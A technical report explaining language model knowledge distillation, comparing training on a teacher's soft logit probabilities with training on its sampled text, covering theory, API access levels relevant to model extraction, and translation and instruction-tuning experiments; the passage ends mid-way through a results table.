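# How much soft logit targets add to language model distillation beyond sampled text

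## What a teacher model can reveal and how a student learns from it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of the ability of a large, expensive one. Often the same company owns both models and can read every number the teacher computes. But a developer can also distil from a model that someone else owns and rents out through an API (application programming interface). In that case, the developer sends prompts and sees only what the provider chooses to return. This always includes text, and some providers add a few of the probabilities from which the model drew that text, which a student can also learn from.

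### From logits to a sampled token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open models that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, used for their experiments, has 151,936 of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

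$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens and the text so far is "The cat slept on the":

| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Log-probability | Probability (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.662 | −0.41 | 0.486 |
| sofa | 3 | 0.244 | −1.41 | 0.295 |
| floor | 2 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.179 |
| moon | −1 | 0.004 | −5.41 | 0.040 |

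A higher temperature flattens the distribution. The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability, and at temperature 1 it equals the logit minus a constant (4.41 in this case). The log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary are therefore enough to compute the distribution at any temperature, just as the logits are.

The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. If it draws "sofa", a customer who receives only the text cannot tell whether that token had a 24% or a 99% chance.

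### Two losses that differ in one ingredient

Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step so that a number called the loss goes down. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In token-level distillation the loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

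The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two are identical. The teacher's distribution is the soft target. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the same objective as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution. That entropy does not depend on the student, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

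In sequence-level distillation the developer has only the teacher's text, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the tokens that the teacher actually produced:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Replacing the teacher's distribution with a hard target, a one-hot vector with probability 1 on the sampled token $y_t$ and 0 on every other token, turns the soft loss into the hard one. Every term of the inner sum vanishes except the one for $y_t$, which is $\log(1/q(y_t))$, or $-\log q(y_t)$. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the same substitution and point out that the result is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard procedure for training a model to reproduce example responses.

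The example shows how the substitution changes a single training step. Suppose the student currently gives mat, sofa, floor and moon probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At temperature 1, the gradient of either loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target's. The soft target therefore gives "mat" an upward push of 0.26 and the other three downward pushes of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.10. If the teacher writes "sofa" and the student trains only on that word, "sofa" gets an upward push of 0.70 and "mat" a *downward* push of 0.40, although the student already underrates "mat". Over many draws from the teacher, the pushes average out to those from the soft target, so sampled text can stand in for the distribution, but it makes the individual steps noisier.

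KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, called forward KL, weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL swaps $p$ and $q$, so it weights each token by the student's probability. In the example, forward KL is 0.20 and reverse KL is 0.33. The token "moon" alone contributes 0.31 to reverse KL, because the student gives it 10% and the teacher gives it less than half a percent. That mistake has little effect on forward KL. The choice between the two matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere.

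Both versions also require the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, or at least require some mapping between their vocabularies. Training on sampled text doesn't require this, because the student's developer can retokenize the text.

### Who writes the text, and what the teacher returns

Neither formula settles where the text $y$ comes from. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes it, or the developer takes it from an existing collection. In on-policy distillation the student writes it and the teacher judges it. This choice is separate from the choice between probabilities and text, and crossing the two gives four methods:

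| | Teacher returns text only | Teacher returns probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes the training text** | Sequence-level distillation: supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | Off-policy token-level distillation: KL to the teacher's distribution at each token of its responses |
| **Student writes the training text** | Black-box on-policy distillation: a substitute score that the developer builds from the teacher's text | On-policy distillation: the teacher's probabilities grade each token of the student's responses |

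In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) made the move between the two right-hand cells adjustable. They vary the fraction of training sequences that the student writes, from 0 to 1, while keeping the loss the same. They raise this fraction because a student in use continues from its own words. After a mistake, it is continuing a text that the teacher would probably never have written, and training on the teacher's text has not prepared it for that.

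In the bottom-left cell, the student writes the text and the developer doesn't have the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher writes the text, its tokens can always serve as one-hot targets. When the student writes it, there are no teacher tokens to use, and using the student's own would only reinforce what the student already does. The developer therefore needs another kind of feedback. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trains a further model to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and rewards the student for responses that this model classifies as the teacher's. This gives one score for a whole response, whereas the teacher's probabilities would give one for every token.

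Published comparisons are often between diagonally opposite cells of this table. If on-policy distillation with teacher probabilities beats supervised fine-tuning on teacher text, the gain could come from the probabilities, from training on the student's own text, or from both. Only a comparison within one row isolates what the probabilities add.

### Levels of access

"Probabilities" and "text" are each a matter of degree. From most to least, a provider can return:

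1. Full logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The student's developer can compute the soft loss exactly.
2. Top-k log-probabilities, covering only the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2 in the example, the developer sees "mat" and "sofa", which together hold 0.906 of the probability, and can infer that the remaining 0.094 lies somewhere else, though not where. For a small Qwen3 model that they had trained on mathematics, Nie and colleagues measured an average hidden remainder of 0.176 at k = 20. If an API returned raw logits for the top k in place of log-probabilities, even the size of the remainder would be unknown.
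3. The log-probability of the sampled token and no other. The developer learns that "sofa" had probability 0.244 and nothing about how the other 0.756 divides.
4. The full text with its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many current models write before they answer. Each token of the working is a hard target.
5. The final answer only, which for a mathematics problem may be a single number.

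*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities, and that these endpoints limited k, the number returned per token, to 5, 8 or 20.

This order is not a ranking of usefulness to a student. Moving from full logits to only the sampled token's log-probability removes numbers but leaves the text intact, whereas hiding the reasoning trace removes text. A provider can do either without the other. For example, it could publish the top 20 log-probabilities for a three-token answer but hide the two thousand tokens of reasoning that led to it. A student might well learn more from the text of that reasoning alone than from the answer with its log-probabilities.

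Another distinction, missing from the list, determines which cells of the table are open to an outsider. An API may return log-probabilities for text its model has just generated. It may also, or instead, score supplied text, meaning that the customer sends in a passage and receives the probability the model would have given each token. Software for running open models treats these as separate features. vLLM is one such program, and its *sampling params* settings include one option for generated tokens and another for the prompt. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a documentation page for similar software, also has separate switches for the logits of generated tokens and those of the input.

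On-policy distillation requires the teacher to score supplied text, because the student writes the responses. In the recipe given in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, the student writes a response and the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in it in a single pass. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. For example, if the student writes that the cat slept on the "moon", and the word's log-probability is −2.30 under the student and −5.41 under the teacher, the reward is −3.11 and training makes the word less likely. This takes only one number per token from the teacher, far less than full logits, but the number must be for the token the student chose. If the API returned only the token the teacher sampled, "moon" would come up about once in 220 attempts.

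If the API lets developers start the model's response, they can work around this by submitting the student's text one prefix at a time, requesting one more token after each prefix, and reading the top-k list. But a thousand-token response takes a thousand requests, and the student's token may not be on the list. So a provider can leave log-probabilities switched on and still make on-policy distillation much more awkward.

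### Where the two kinds of target come from

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the standard reference for soft targets, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compressed large image and speech classifiers, or groups of them, into single smaller models. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot, and the student can learn from this ratio how the teacher generalises. They raised the temperature to make such small probabilities large enough to affect training. In the slides for a 2014 talk, *Dark knowledge*, they gave this hidden information its name and noted that a hard target among N classes conveys at most log N bits, which is about 17 bits per token for Qwen3's vocabulary. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge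 Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) applied distillation to machine translation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, but there are too many possible sentences to enumerate. They therefore searched the teacher's likely outputs for the best sentence they could find and trained the student on it as if it were an ordinary translation. They mention sampling from the teacher as an alternative, and this report's hard targets are usually sampled.

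Early evidence for dark knowledge came from Hinton and colleagues, who trained a speech model on 3% of the available data. With hard targets, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% of test frames and then fell. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to that model's 58.9%. They also trained a student on handwritten digits with every 3 removed. After they corrected its bias for that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

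But the speech experiment compared a teacher's probabilities with the labels that came with the data. A developer copying a language model chooses instead between the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's own samples, which already carry what the teacher has learned and come in whatever quantity the developer is willing to pay for. Part of the benefit of soft targets may also have little to do with dark knowledge. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), notes that soft targets work partly like label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming overconfident by moving a little probability from the correct label to all the others. To the extent that soft targets help for that reason, a developer can get some of the same benefit from plain label smoothing, which needs no teacher.

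Kim and Rush trained their word-level students on the teacher's probabilities for human translations, and their sequence-level students on sentences the teacher generated. The two groups therefore differ in the source of the text as well as the type of target, which complicates the comparison between them.

### Why a provider cares

A company that sells access to a model has to provide the text, because that is what its customers pay for. It can forbid them to train competing models on that text, and van Duijn and colleagues note that most commercial terms of service do, but this does little to stop someone willing to break the terms. Log-probabilities are optional, and the company can stop providing them at any time. Nie and colleagues describe the assumption behind such limits as a belief that they offer "meaningful protection against model extraction", which means copying a model through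 its API.

That belief holds only if text alone leaves the copier noticeably worse off. We therefore need to know how much a student improves when its developer, who can already buy as much of the teacher's text as the budget allows, also gets the probabilities. The answer can depend on how improvement is measured. The soft loss directly rewards fidelity, the closeness of the student's probabilities to the teacher's, but a competitor wants a model that solves problems and writes working code, and has little reason to care whether it gives "moon" the same 0.4% as the teacher does. For that competitor, the value of log-probabilities is the extra tasks the student gets right, or the money saved in reaching the same score.

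## What theory says the full distribution is worth

When the teacher writes the training text, its sampled tokens and its full probabilities steer the student towards the same goal. To see why, take one context $c$, meaning the prompt and all the text so far, and call the student's parameters $\theta$. If the teacher draws token $y$ from $p(\cdot \mid c)$, the gradient of the hard loss is $-\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid c)$. Its average over the teacher's draws is

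$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid c)\right] = -\sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(v \mid c) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p(v \mid c) \log \frac{p(v \mid c)}{q_\theta(v \mid c)}$$

The first step expands the average. The second adds $p \log p$ to each term, which doesn't change the gradient because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. The right-hand side is the gradient of forward KL, the soft loss. The same holds for whole responses, because the teacher generates the preceding tokens in both cases, so the student trains on the same contexts equally often. With unlimited data, the same student minimizes both losses, even if it is too small to match the teacher.

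The argument assumes that the teacher samples at temperature 1 and does not discard unlikely tokens. If the provider samples at a lower temperature, the student learns a sharper distribution than the teacher's original one. The argument also fails for text the student writes, where the usual objective is reverse KL, which requires a separate analysis.

### What the probabilities remove

The two gradients are equal only on average. For a single token's logit, the push from a sampled target has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for that token. In the example of the sleeping cat, the push on "mat" averages 0.26 with either target, but with sampled tokens it has a standard deviation of 0.47. As the student improves, the average shrinks towards zero while the standard deviation stays at 0.47, so late in training most of what a single sampled token contributes is noise.

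*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) bases its statistical account of soft labels on a comparison of two ways to estimate a student's risk, which is its average loss on new data. A developer can use one sampled label per example or the true probabilities of all the labels. Both estimates are unbiased, and the one from the probabilities never has the higher variance. The variances are equal only if the label is certain or the student has the same loss on every label that could occur.

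A result in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the size of the difference for gradients:

$$\text{Cov}(g_{\text{hard}}) = \text{Cov}(g_{\text{soft}}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(g_{\text{hard}} \mid c)\right]$$

The proof is for time-series forecasting models, but it doesn't rely on anything specific to them. The first term on the right is noise from sampling the contexts in the training batch, and the second is noise from sampling the teacher's next token in each context. Soft targets remove only the second, so they don't replace a wide range of prompts.

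Menon and colleagues tested their account on two overlapping clouds of points whose true class probabilities they knew. Students trained on those probabilities did better than those trained on sampled labels. The advantage was largest when there were few training examples or the clouds overlapped heavily.

When the teacher's probabilities are wrong, the error has a variance part, which falls as the student gets more examples, and a part that depends on how far the teacher is from the truth, which more examples don't reduce. In one experiment with image classifiers, deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond a depth of 14 layers their probabilities got worse and so did their students. This is a reason to prefer real labels to a poor teacher, but not to prefer text sampled from a language model to its probabilities, since the model draws that text from the same faulty probabilities.

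### Counting samples in one context

Suppose a developer wants to find out one of the teacher's probabilities from text alone, by submitting the same context $n$ times and counting. The estimate of a probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which relative to $p$ itself is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. For a token with probability 0.02, a relative error of 10% requires

$$n = \frac{0.98}{0.02 \times 0.1^2} = 4{,}900$$

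samples. A single query that returns logits gives the same probability exactly. The word "moon" in the cat example, at just under half a percent, would take about 22,000 samples.

In a context where one token has probability 0.99, such as the last piece of a long word, the same formula gives $n \approx 1$. The developer draws the likely token 99 times out of 100, and a student that puts all its probability on that token is off by only 0.01. The standard deviation of the push on that token's logit is 0.10. Estimating how the remaining 1% divides among the other tokens would still take thousands of samples, but errors in that division can misplace at most 0.01 of the probability.

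Most of the value of the full distribution should therefore come from positions where the teacher is uncertain about the next token. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi tested this on GPT-2 in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (2026). They sorted web text into subsets by how uncertain a model was about each next token, then trained small students on each subset, using either the text itself or a larger model's probabilities as targets. On every subset, the students trained on probabilities reached a given loss in fewer steps, and the reduction was largest where uncertainty was highest.

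*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, where distillation helped most on hard-to-predict tokens. Label smoothing should instead help most on easy tokens, where it corrects overconfidence. This counts against the idea that soft targets work mainly as label smoothing, at least in pretraining. However, both experiments compare the teacher's probabilities with ordinary text rather than text the teacher wrote, so some of the benefit may come from the teacher's knowledge rather than from reduced noise.

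### Three rates for a lookup table

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) studies how the disadvantage of learning from samples grows with the number of contexts. The teacher receives one of $|S|$ possible inputs and draws one of $|A|$ possible labels. For a language model, the input is the context and the label is the next token. The student sees $n$ independent input-label pairs and tries to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

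They measure error in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. The student in the cat example, which gave the four words 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, has an error of 0.26. Zhao and Zhu average this over inputs, weighting each by how often it comes up. They prove how fast the error must fall for the hardest possible teacher, and give methods that achieve these rates up to logarithmic factors:

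| What the student sees with each input | Error rate | Value for $\lvert S\rvert$ = 1,000, $\lvert A\rvert$ = 100, $n$ = 10 million | Samples for a value of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert \lvert A\rvert / n}$ | 0.1 | 1 billion |
| The sampled label and its probability | $\lvert S\rvert \lvert A\rvert / n$ | 0.01 | 10 million |
| The probabilities of all labels | $\lvert S\rvert / n$ | 0.0001 | 100,000 |

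The formulas show how the amount of data needed grows as the target error shrinks, but they drop constants, so the numbers don't predict actual error. To halve the error, a student with labels alone needs four times as many samples, while a student that also gets probabilities needs twice as many.

A rough calculation shows where the rates come from. If the samples are spread evenly, each input gets $m = n/|S|$ of them. With labels alone, the student estimates $|A|$ probabilities by counting, and the total error falls as $\sqrt{|A|/m}$. If each label comes with its probability, the student has the exact probability after seeing the label once, so its only errors are on labels it has not yet seen. A label of probability $p$ is still unseen after $m$ draws with probability $(1-p)^m$, so on average it adds $p(1-p)^m$ to the missing probability. This is at most $1/m$, so $|A|$ labels together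 add at most $|A|/m$. With all the probabilities, a single sample of an input gives its full distribution, so errors remain only on unseen inputs, and the same argument applied to those gives $|S|/n$.

The square root depends on how error is measured. In KL divergence, which the training loss measures, counting errors fall as $1/n$. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) use one algorithm for both kinds of target, adding either a one-hot vector or the teacher's whole distribution to a running count. For a lookup table, they prove that the student's total divergence from its target over $T$ rounds of training grows only as $\log T$, with or without logits. Full probabilities still do better by this measure, because they leave no error on inputs the student has seen, but the gap looks smaller.

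Zhao and Zhu's rate for sampled labels also improves when the teacher is nearly certain. Let $\xi$ be twice the probability that the teacher gives to everything except its favourite label, in the context where it is least certain. The error with labels alone is then at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,|S||A|}{n}} + \frac{|S|}{n}$$

If the teacher is certain in every context, $\xi$ is zero and labels alone reach $|S|/n$, the same rate as full probabilities. Labels also reach a $1/n$ rate if $\xi$ is no larger than about $1/n$. If the most likely label has probability 0.99 in every context, $\xi$ is 0.02 and the value in the table falls sevenfold, from 0.1 to about 0.014. For a fixed $\xi$, however, the square-root rate eventually dominates as $n$ grows. The bound also depends on the single least certain context. A language model always has some contexts in which many tokens are plausible,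 so the formula understates how well text works for a model that is certain nearly everywhere.

The middle row of the table hides a trap for a developer whose API returns the log-probability of the sampled token. It seems natural to multiply each token's loss by the returned probability, since the soft loss also contains the product $p \log q$. But the sampling has already weighted the tokens by $p$, because likely tokens turn up more often. Multiplying by $p$ again weights them by $p^2$, and Zhao and Zhu prove that the student converges to the normalised square of the teacher's distribution:

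$$q(v) \to \frac{p(v)^2}{\sum_u p(u)^2}$$

In the cat example, "mat" would rise from 0.66 to 0.87, "sofa" would fall from 0.24 to 0.12 and "moon" would almost vanish. This is the teacher's distribution at temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The squaring is harmless only if the teacher is certain or gives every label the same probability. Here it leaves the student with an error of 0.20 that more data does not remove. Zhao and Zhu correct this by minimising the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities for the sampled label, which achieves the rate in the table. An API that returns the top k log-probabilities gives more information than the sampled label's log-probability alone, but truncation can introduce its own bias.

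In simulations, the student with the weighted loss failed to converge, while the other three students converged. On teachers built to be as hard as possible, which is the worst case the table describes, the errors fell at the predicted rates. But with an easier teacher that stayed the same as $n$ grew, errors with full probabilities could fall exponentially.

### From a lookup table to a language model

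Zhao and Zhu's student keeps a separate entry for every input and can't apply what it learns about one to another. No language model could learn that way, because Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than $10^{51}$ possible contexts of just ten tokens. When $|S|$ is that much larger than $n$, all three formulas exceed 1, the largest possible error, so they give no useful bound. Long contexts also almost never repeat, so an ordinary training set has one sample per context rather than 4,900.

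Students learn from such data because they share parameters between contexts, so a thousand different sentences about where cats sleep can serve as a thousand samples of roughly the same distribution. Most students are also pretrained, so they already assign low probability to nearly every token in the vocabulary after "The cat slept on the". Zhao and Zhu leave both generalisation and pretraining to future work.

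Xie and colleagues analyse students that do generalise. Their students and teachers are generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The teacher sees all the features of each input and the student sees only some, so the student cannot match the teacher exactly. They prove that training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same student. In both cases, the remaining error after $t$ training steps shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, but the gradients are noisier with sampled labels. Near the best student, the noise with soft targets comes only from the mismatch between the student's and the teacher's predictions, while sampled labels add noise from their own randomness.

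In this setting, training on probabilities reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change the rate at which error falls as examples are added. If the randomness of the labels adds three times as much variance as the mismatch, a developer with only labels needs four times as many examples as one with probabilities, whether the target error is large or small. If the labels are nearly certain, the difference is negligible. This setting is probably a better guide than the lookup table to training a small model on a large one's text, although real language models are far from linear.

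The gap can be much wider if the student can match the teacher exactly. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analysed linear classifiers that choose between two classes. The teacher multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A student that sees the probability can recover the sum, which gives it one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1. The input (1, 1) gets a probability of 0.731, so its sum is 1, and the input (1, 0) gets 0.881, so its sum is 2. Those two equations determine both weights. The student would learn from hard labels only that both sums are positive, which is true for infinitely many pairs of weights.

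Phuong and Lampert prove that gradient descent finds the teacher's exact weights once the number of examples reaches $d$, the number of features. With fewer examples, it finds the closest approximation the examples allow, and adding an example never makes it worse. Standard guarantees for hard labels become useful only when there are many more examples than features.

This result shows that soft targets can keep their advantage even when the student generalises, because here every example informs the student about all inputs. But it depends on the student having the same form as the teacher, and Fang and colleagues note that it does not directly extend to broader classes of model. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, moved towards broader classes by studying very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. In their experiments,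 disagreement with the teacher fell fastest when the targets were purely soft. They also showed that Phuong and Lampert's guarantee for small samples is uninformative for such networks, because it allows the student to be wrong every time.

Ji and Zhu found that a small share of hard labels can correct an imperfect teacher's errors. But those labels were the true answers, whereas labels sampled from the teacher would repeat its mistakes.

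### When the copier chooses the context

So far the inputs have been random, but an API customer chooses its own prompts. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) shows how much a copier can learn this way without seeing any probabilities. The copier makes conditional queries, each time submitting the beginning of a text and receiving one randomly sampled continuation.

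The result applies to models of low rank. A model's rank is the rank of a table with a column for every possible beginning and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. If the rank is $r$, every column is a weighted sum of the same $r$ columns. Hidden Markov models are one example of low-rank models. They are older language models that move at random between $r$ internal states and emit a symbol from each.

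Liu and Moitra's algorithm first estimates probabilities by sampling many continuations of chosen beginnings. It then looks for a small set of beginnings from which it can approximate the rest. To generate text, it tracks weights on these beginnings and corrects them after every token, since small errors would otherwise compound over a long text. Liu and Moitra prove that the copy comes within any chosen total variation distance $\eta$ of the original, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and $1/\eta$. Learning the same models from random samples is believed to be computationally intractable in the worst case. Being able to choose the context is therefore enough to avoid that obstacle, even without log-probabilities.

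But a polynomial number of queries can still be impossibly large, and nobody has shown that modern language models have low rank in this sense. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) regard hidden Markov models as too simple to write meaningful text, and instead build the table from log-probabilities, which in real models come much closer to low rank. They prove that a copier can learn such a model efficiently if it can submit any context and receive the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary. A copier could estimate these from sampled text, but the theorem's condition counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including tokens that the teacher almost never writes. By the arithmetic above, estimating the log-probability of each of those rare tokens would take far more than 4,900 samples.

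Even with logits, the theorem does not quite apply to real models. When Golowich and colleagues approximated the table of OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank, and the proof requires a much faster decline. However, when they ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model trained on children's stories, the copy wrote readable sentences.

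### Closeness to the teacher and success at tasks

Zhao and Zhu, Liu and Moitra, and Golowich and colleagues all measure error in total variation, which measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not how well it performs tasks. The student in the cat example has an error of 0.26, but "mat" is the most likely word for both models, so a program that always takes the most likely token would write the same sentence with either one. A smaller error can do far more damage to task performance. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and at each step the teacher makes a mistake with probability 0.001 and the student with probability 0.05. The total variation at each step is only about 0.05, but the teacher completes 90% of its solutions without a mistake and the student fewer than 1%.

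No bound on total variation can distinguish these cases. Experiments have found students that improve at tasks for reasons other than matching the teacher more closely. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) reports this for students trained on a mix of hard and soft targets.

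## Post-training experiments that compare full distributions with sampled text

Few researchers have trained two copies of the same student on the same teacher-written responses, one with the sampled tokens as targets and the other with the teacher's probabilities. Most researchers want the best way to compress their own model, so they change the source of the text and the type of target together. But several studies trained enough versions of a student to show roughly how much each change contributes.

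### Translation models

Kim and Rush tested their word-level and sequence-level students on translation from English into German and from Thai into English. The word-level students' targets were an equal mix of the human words and the teacher's probabilities. A combined group trained, like the sequence-level students, on the teacher's translations, but also received its probabilities at each word. The table gives their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human reference translations, when the models translated with beam search, a method that keeps the five best partial translations at each step:

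| Student | Human translations | Human translations, teacher's probabilities | Teacher's translations | Teacher's translations and probabilities | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 84 million parameters | 17.6 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| English–German, 49 million | 16.9 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Thai–English, 8 million | 12.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 15.7 |

Replacing human translations with the teacher's raised the score by 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 points. Adding probabilities to the teacher's translations then changed it by −0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points. The probabilities didn't help the largest student, but they helped the smallest about as much as the teacher's text did. The Thai data had only 90,000 sentence pairs, against 4 million for German, so the result fits the expectation that soft targets help most when data is scarce. But the Thai student was also by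 far the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of model size.

Training on sampled text leads to the same student as training on probabilities in the long run, but these translations came from beam search, which returns something close to the teacher's single most likely translation. This text leaves out the alternatives, and adding the teacher's probabilities restores some of them. For the largest student, sequence-level training raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the human test translations, from 8.2 to 22.7. Adding probabilities brought it down to 10.9 but did not improve the BLEU score.

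Kim and Rush suspect that sequence-level training works because it discards alternatives, which lets a small student model focus on the translations its teacher rates as most likely. If they are right, a small translation model does better without some of the information in the full distribution.

### Experiments with student-written text

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, compared four ways to train students to follow instructions. They fine-tuned the teachers on about 12,500 human-written responses, then gave GPT-4 each student's answers along with reference answers and asked it to score both from 1 to 10. The table shows the students' total as a percentage of the references' total, averaged over three test sets:

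| Student and teacher | Human responses | Human responses, teacher's probabilities | Teacher's responses | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B from 13B | 43.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| OPT 2.7B from 13B | 46.4 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 6.7B from 13B | 60.5 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA 7B from 13B | 67.9 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

For three of the four students, training on the teacher's probabilities for human text and training on the teacher's own text gave scores less than a point apart. The 2.7-billion-parameter student scored six points higher with the probabilities, but it is unclear why, since a smaller and a larger student from the same family did not benefit. By ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, the probabilities helped this student on three of five test sets and hurt it on the other two.

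MiniLLM beat training on the teacher's text by between 2 and 10 points. In this method, the student writes most of the training text and learns by reverse KL. The method also changes the student's starting point to a model fine-tuned on the human responses, and adds training on general web text so that the student does not forget what it knew. A customer who receives only text could not run the method as published, because it uses the teacher's probabilities throughout. The teacher's distribution makes up a fifth of the mixture from which the student draws each token, which stops the student from producing degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher happens to score highly. Part of the gradient also sums over the whole vocabulary.

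Agarwal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of student-written text with generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), their method of varying the student's share of the training text. They distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million, all starting from the same kind of fine-tuned model. The gains from training on student-written text were 2.1 times those from the older methods in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. These multiples can make the practical difference look larger than it is. In translation, the teacher scored 28 BLEU and the smallest student started at 25.6, so matching the teacher would have added only 2.4 points.

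The saving in data was larger. In summarization, the smallest student did better when trained on its own summaries of 10,000 articles, graded with the teacher's probabilities, than when trained on the teacher's probabilities for human summaries in the full dataset, which is 20 times as large. Together with the MiniLLM results, this suggests that the probabilities are more useful for grading what the student writes than for annotating a fixed text. It doesn't show how well student-written text would work with a different grader.

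Agarwal and colleagues left the sequence-level students out of their instruction-tuning experiments, which used 5.36 million examples, because generating that much teacher text would have taken too much compute. A developer who owns the teacher has a practical reason to prefer probabilities, largely separate from how much the student learns. The teacher can score an existing text in a single pass, but it has to generate a new one token by token.

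### From 10,000 to 939,000 examples

All the students so far were small or learned from fairly little data. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit holds at the scale of a modern instruction-tuning run. They used subsets of 10,000 or more examples from Tulu 3, an open collection of 939,000 prompts with responses. For each subset, they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the teacher, then trained Llama students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters either by SFT on the dataset's responses or by GKD.

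The students' scores are averages over five benchmarks. BBH tests multi-step reasoning, GPQA has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects. IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

| Examples | 1B SFT | 1B GKD | 3B SFT | 3B GKD | 8B SFT | 8B GKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
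| 20,000 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| 40,000 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| 150,000 | 24.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 939,000 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

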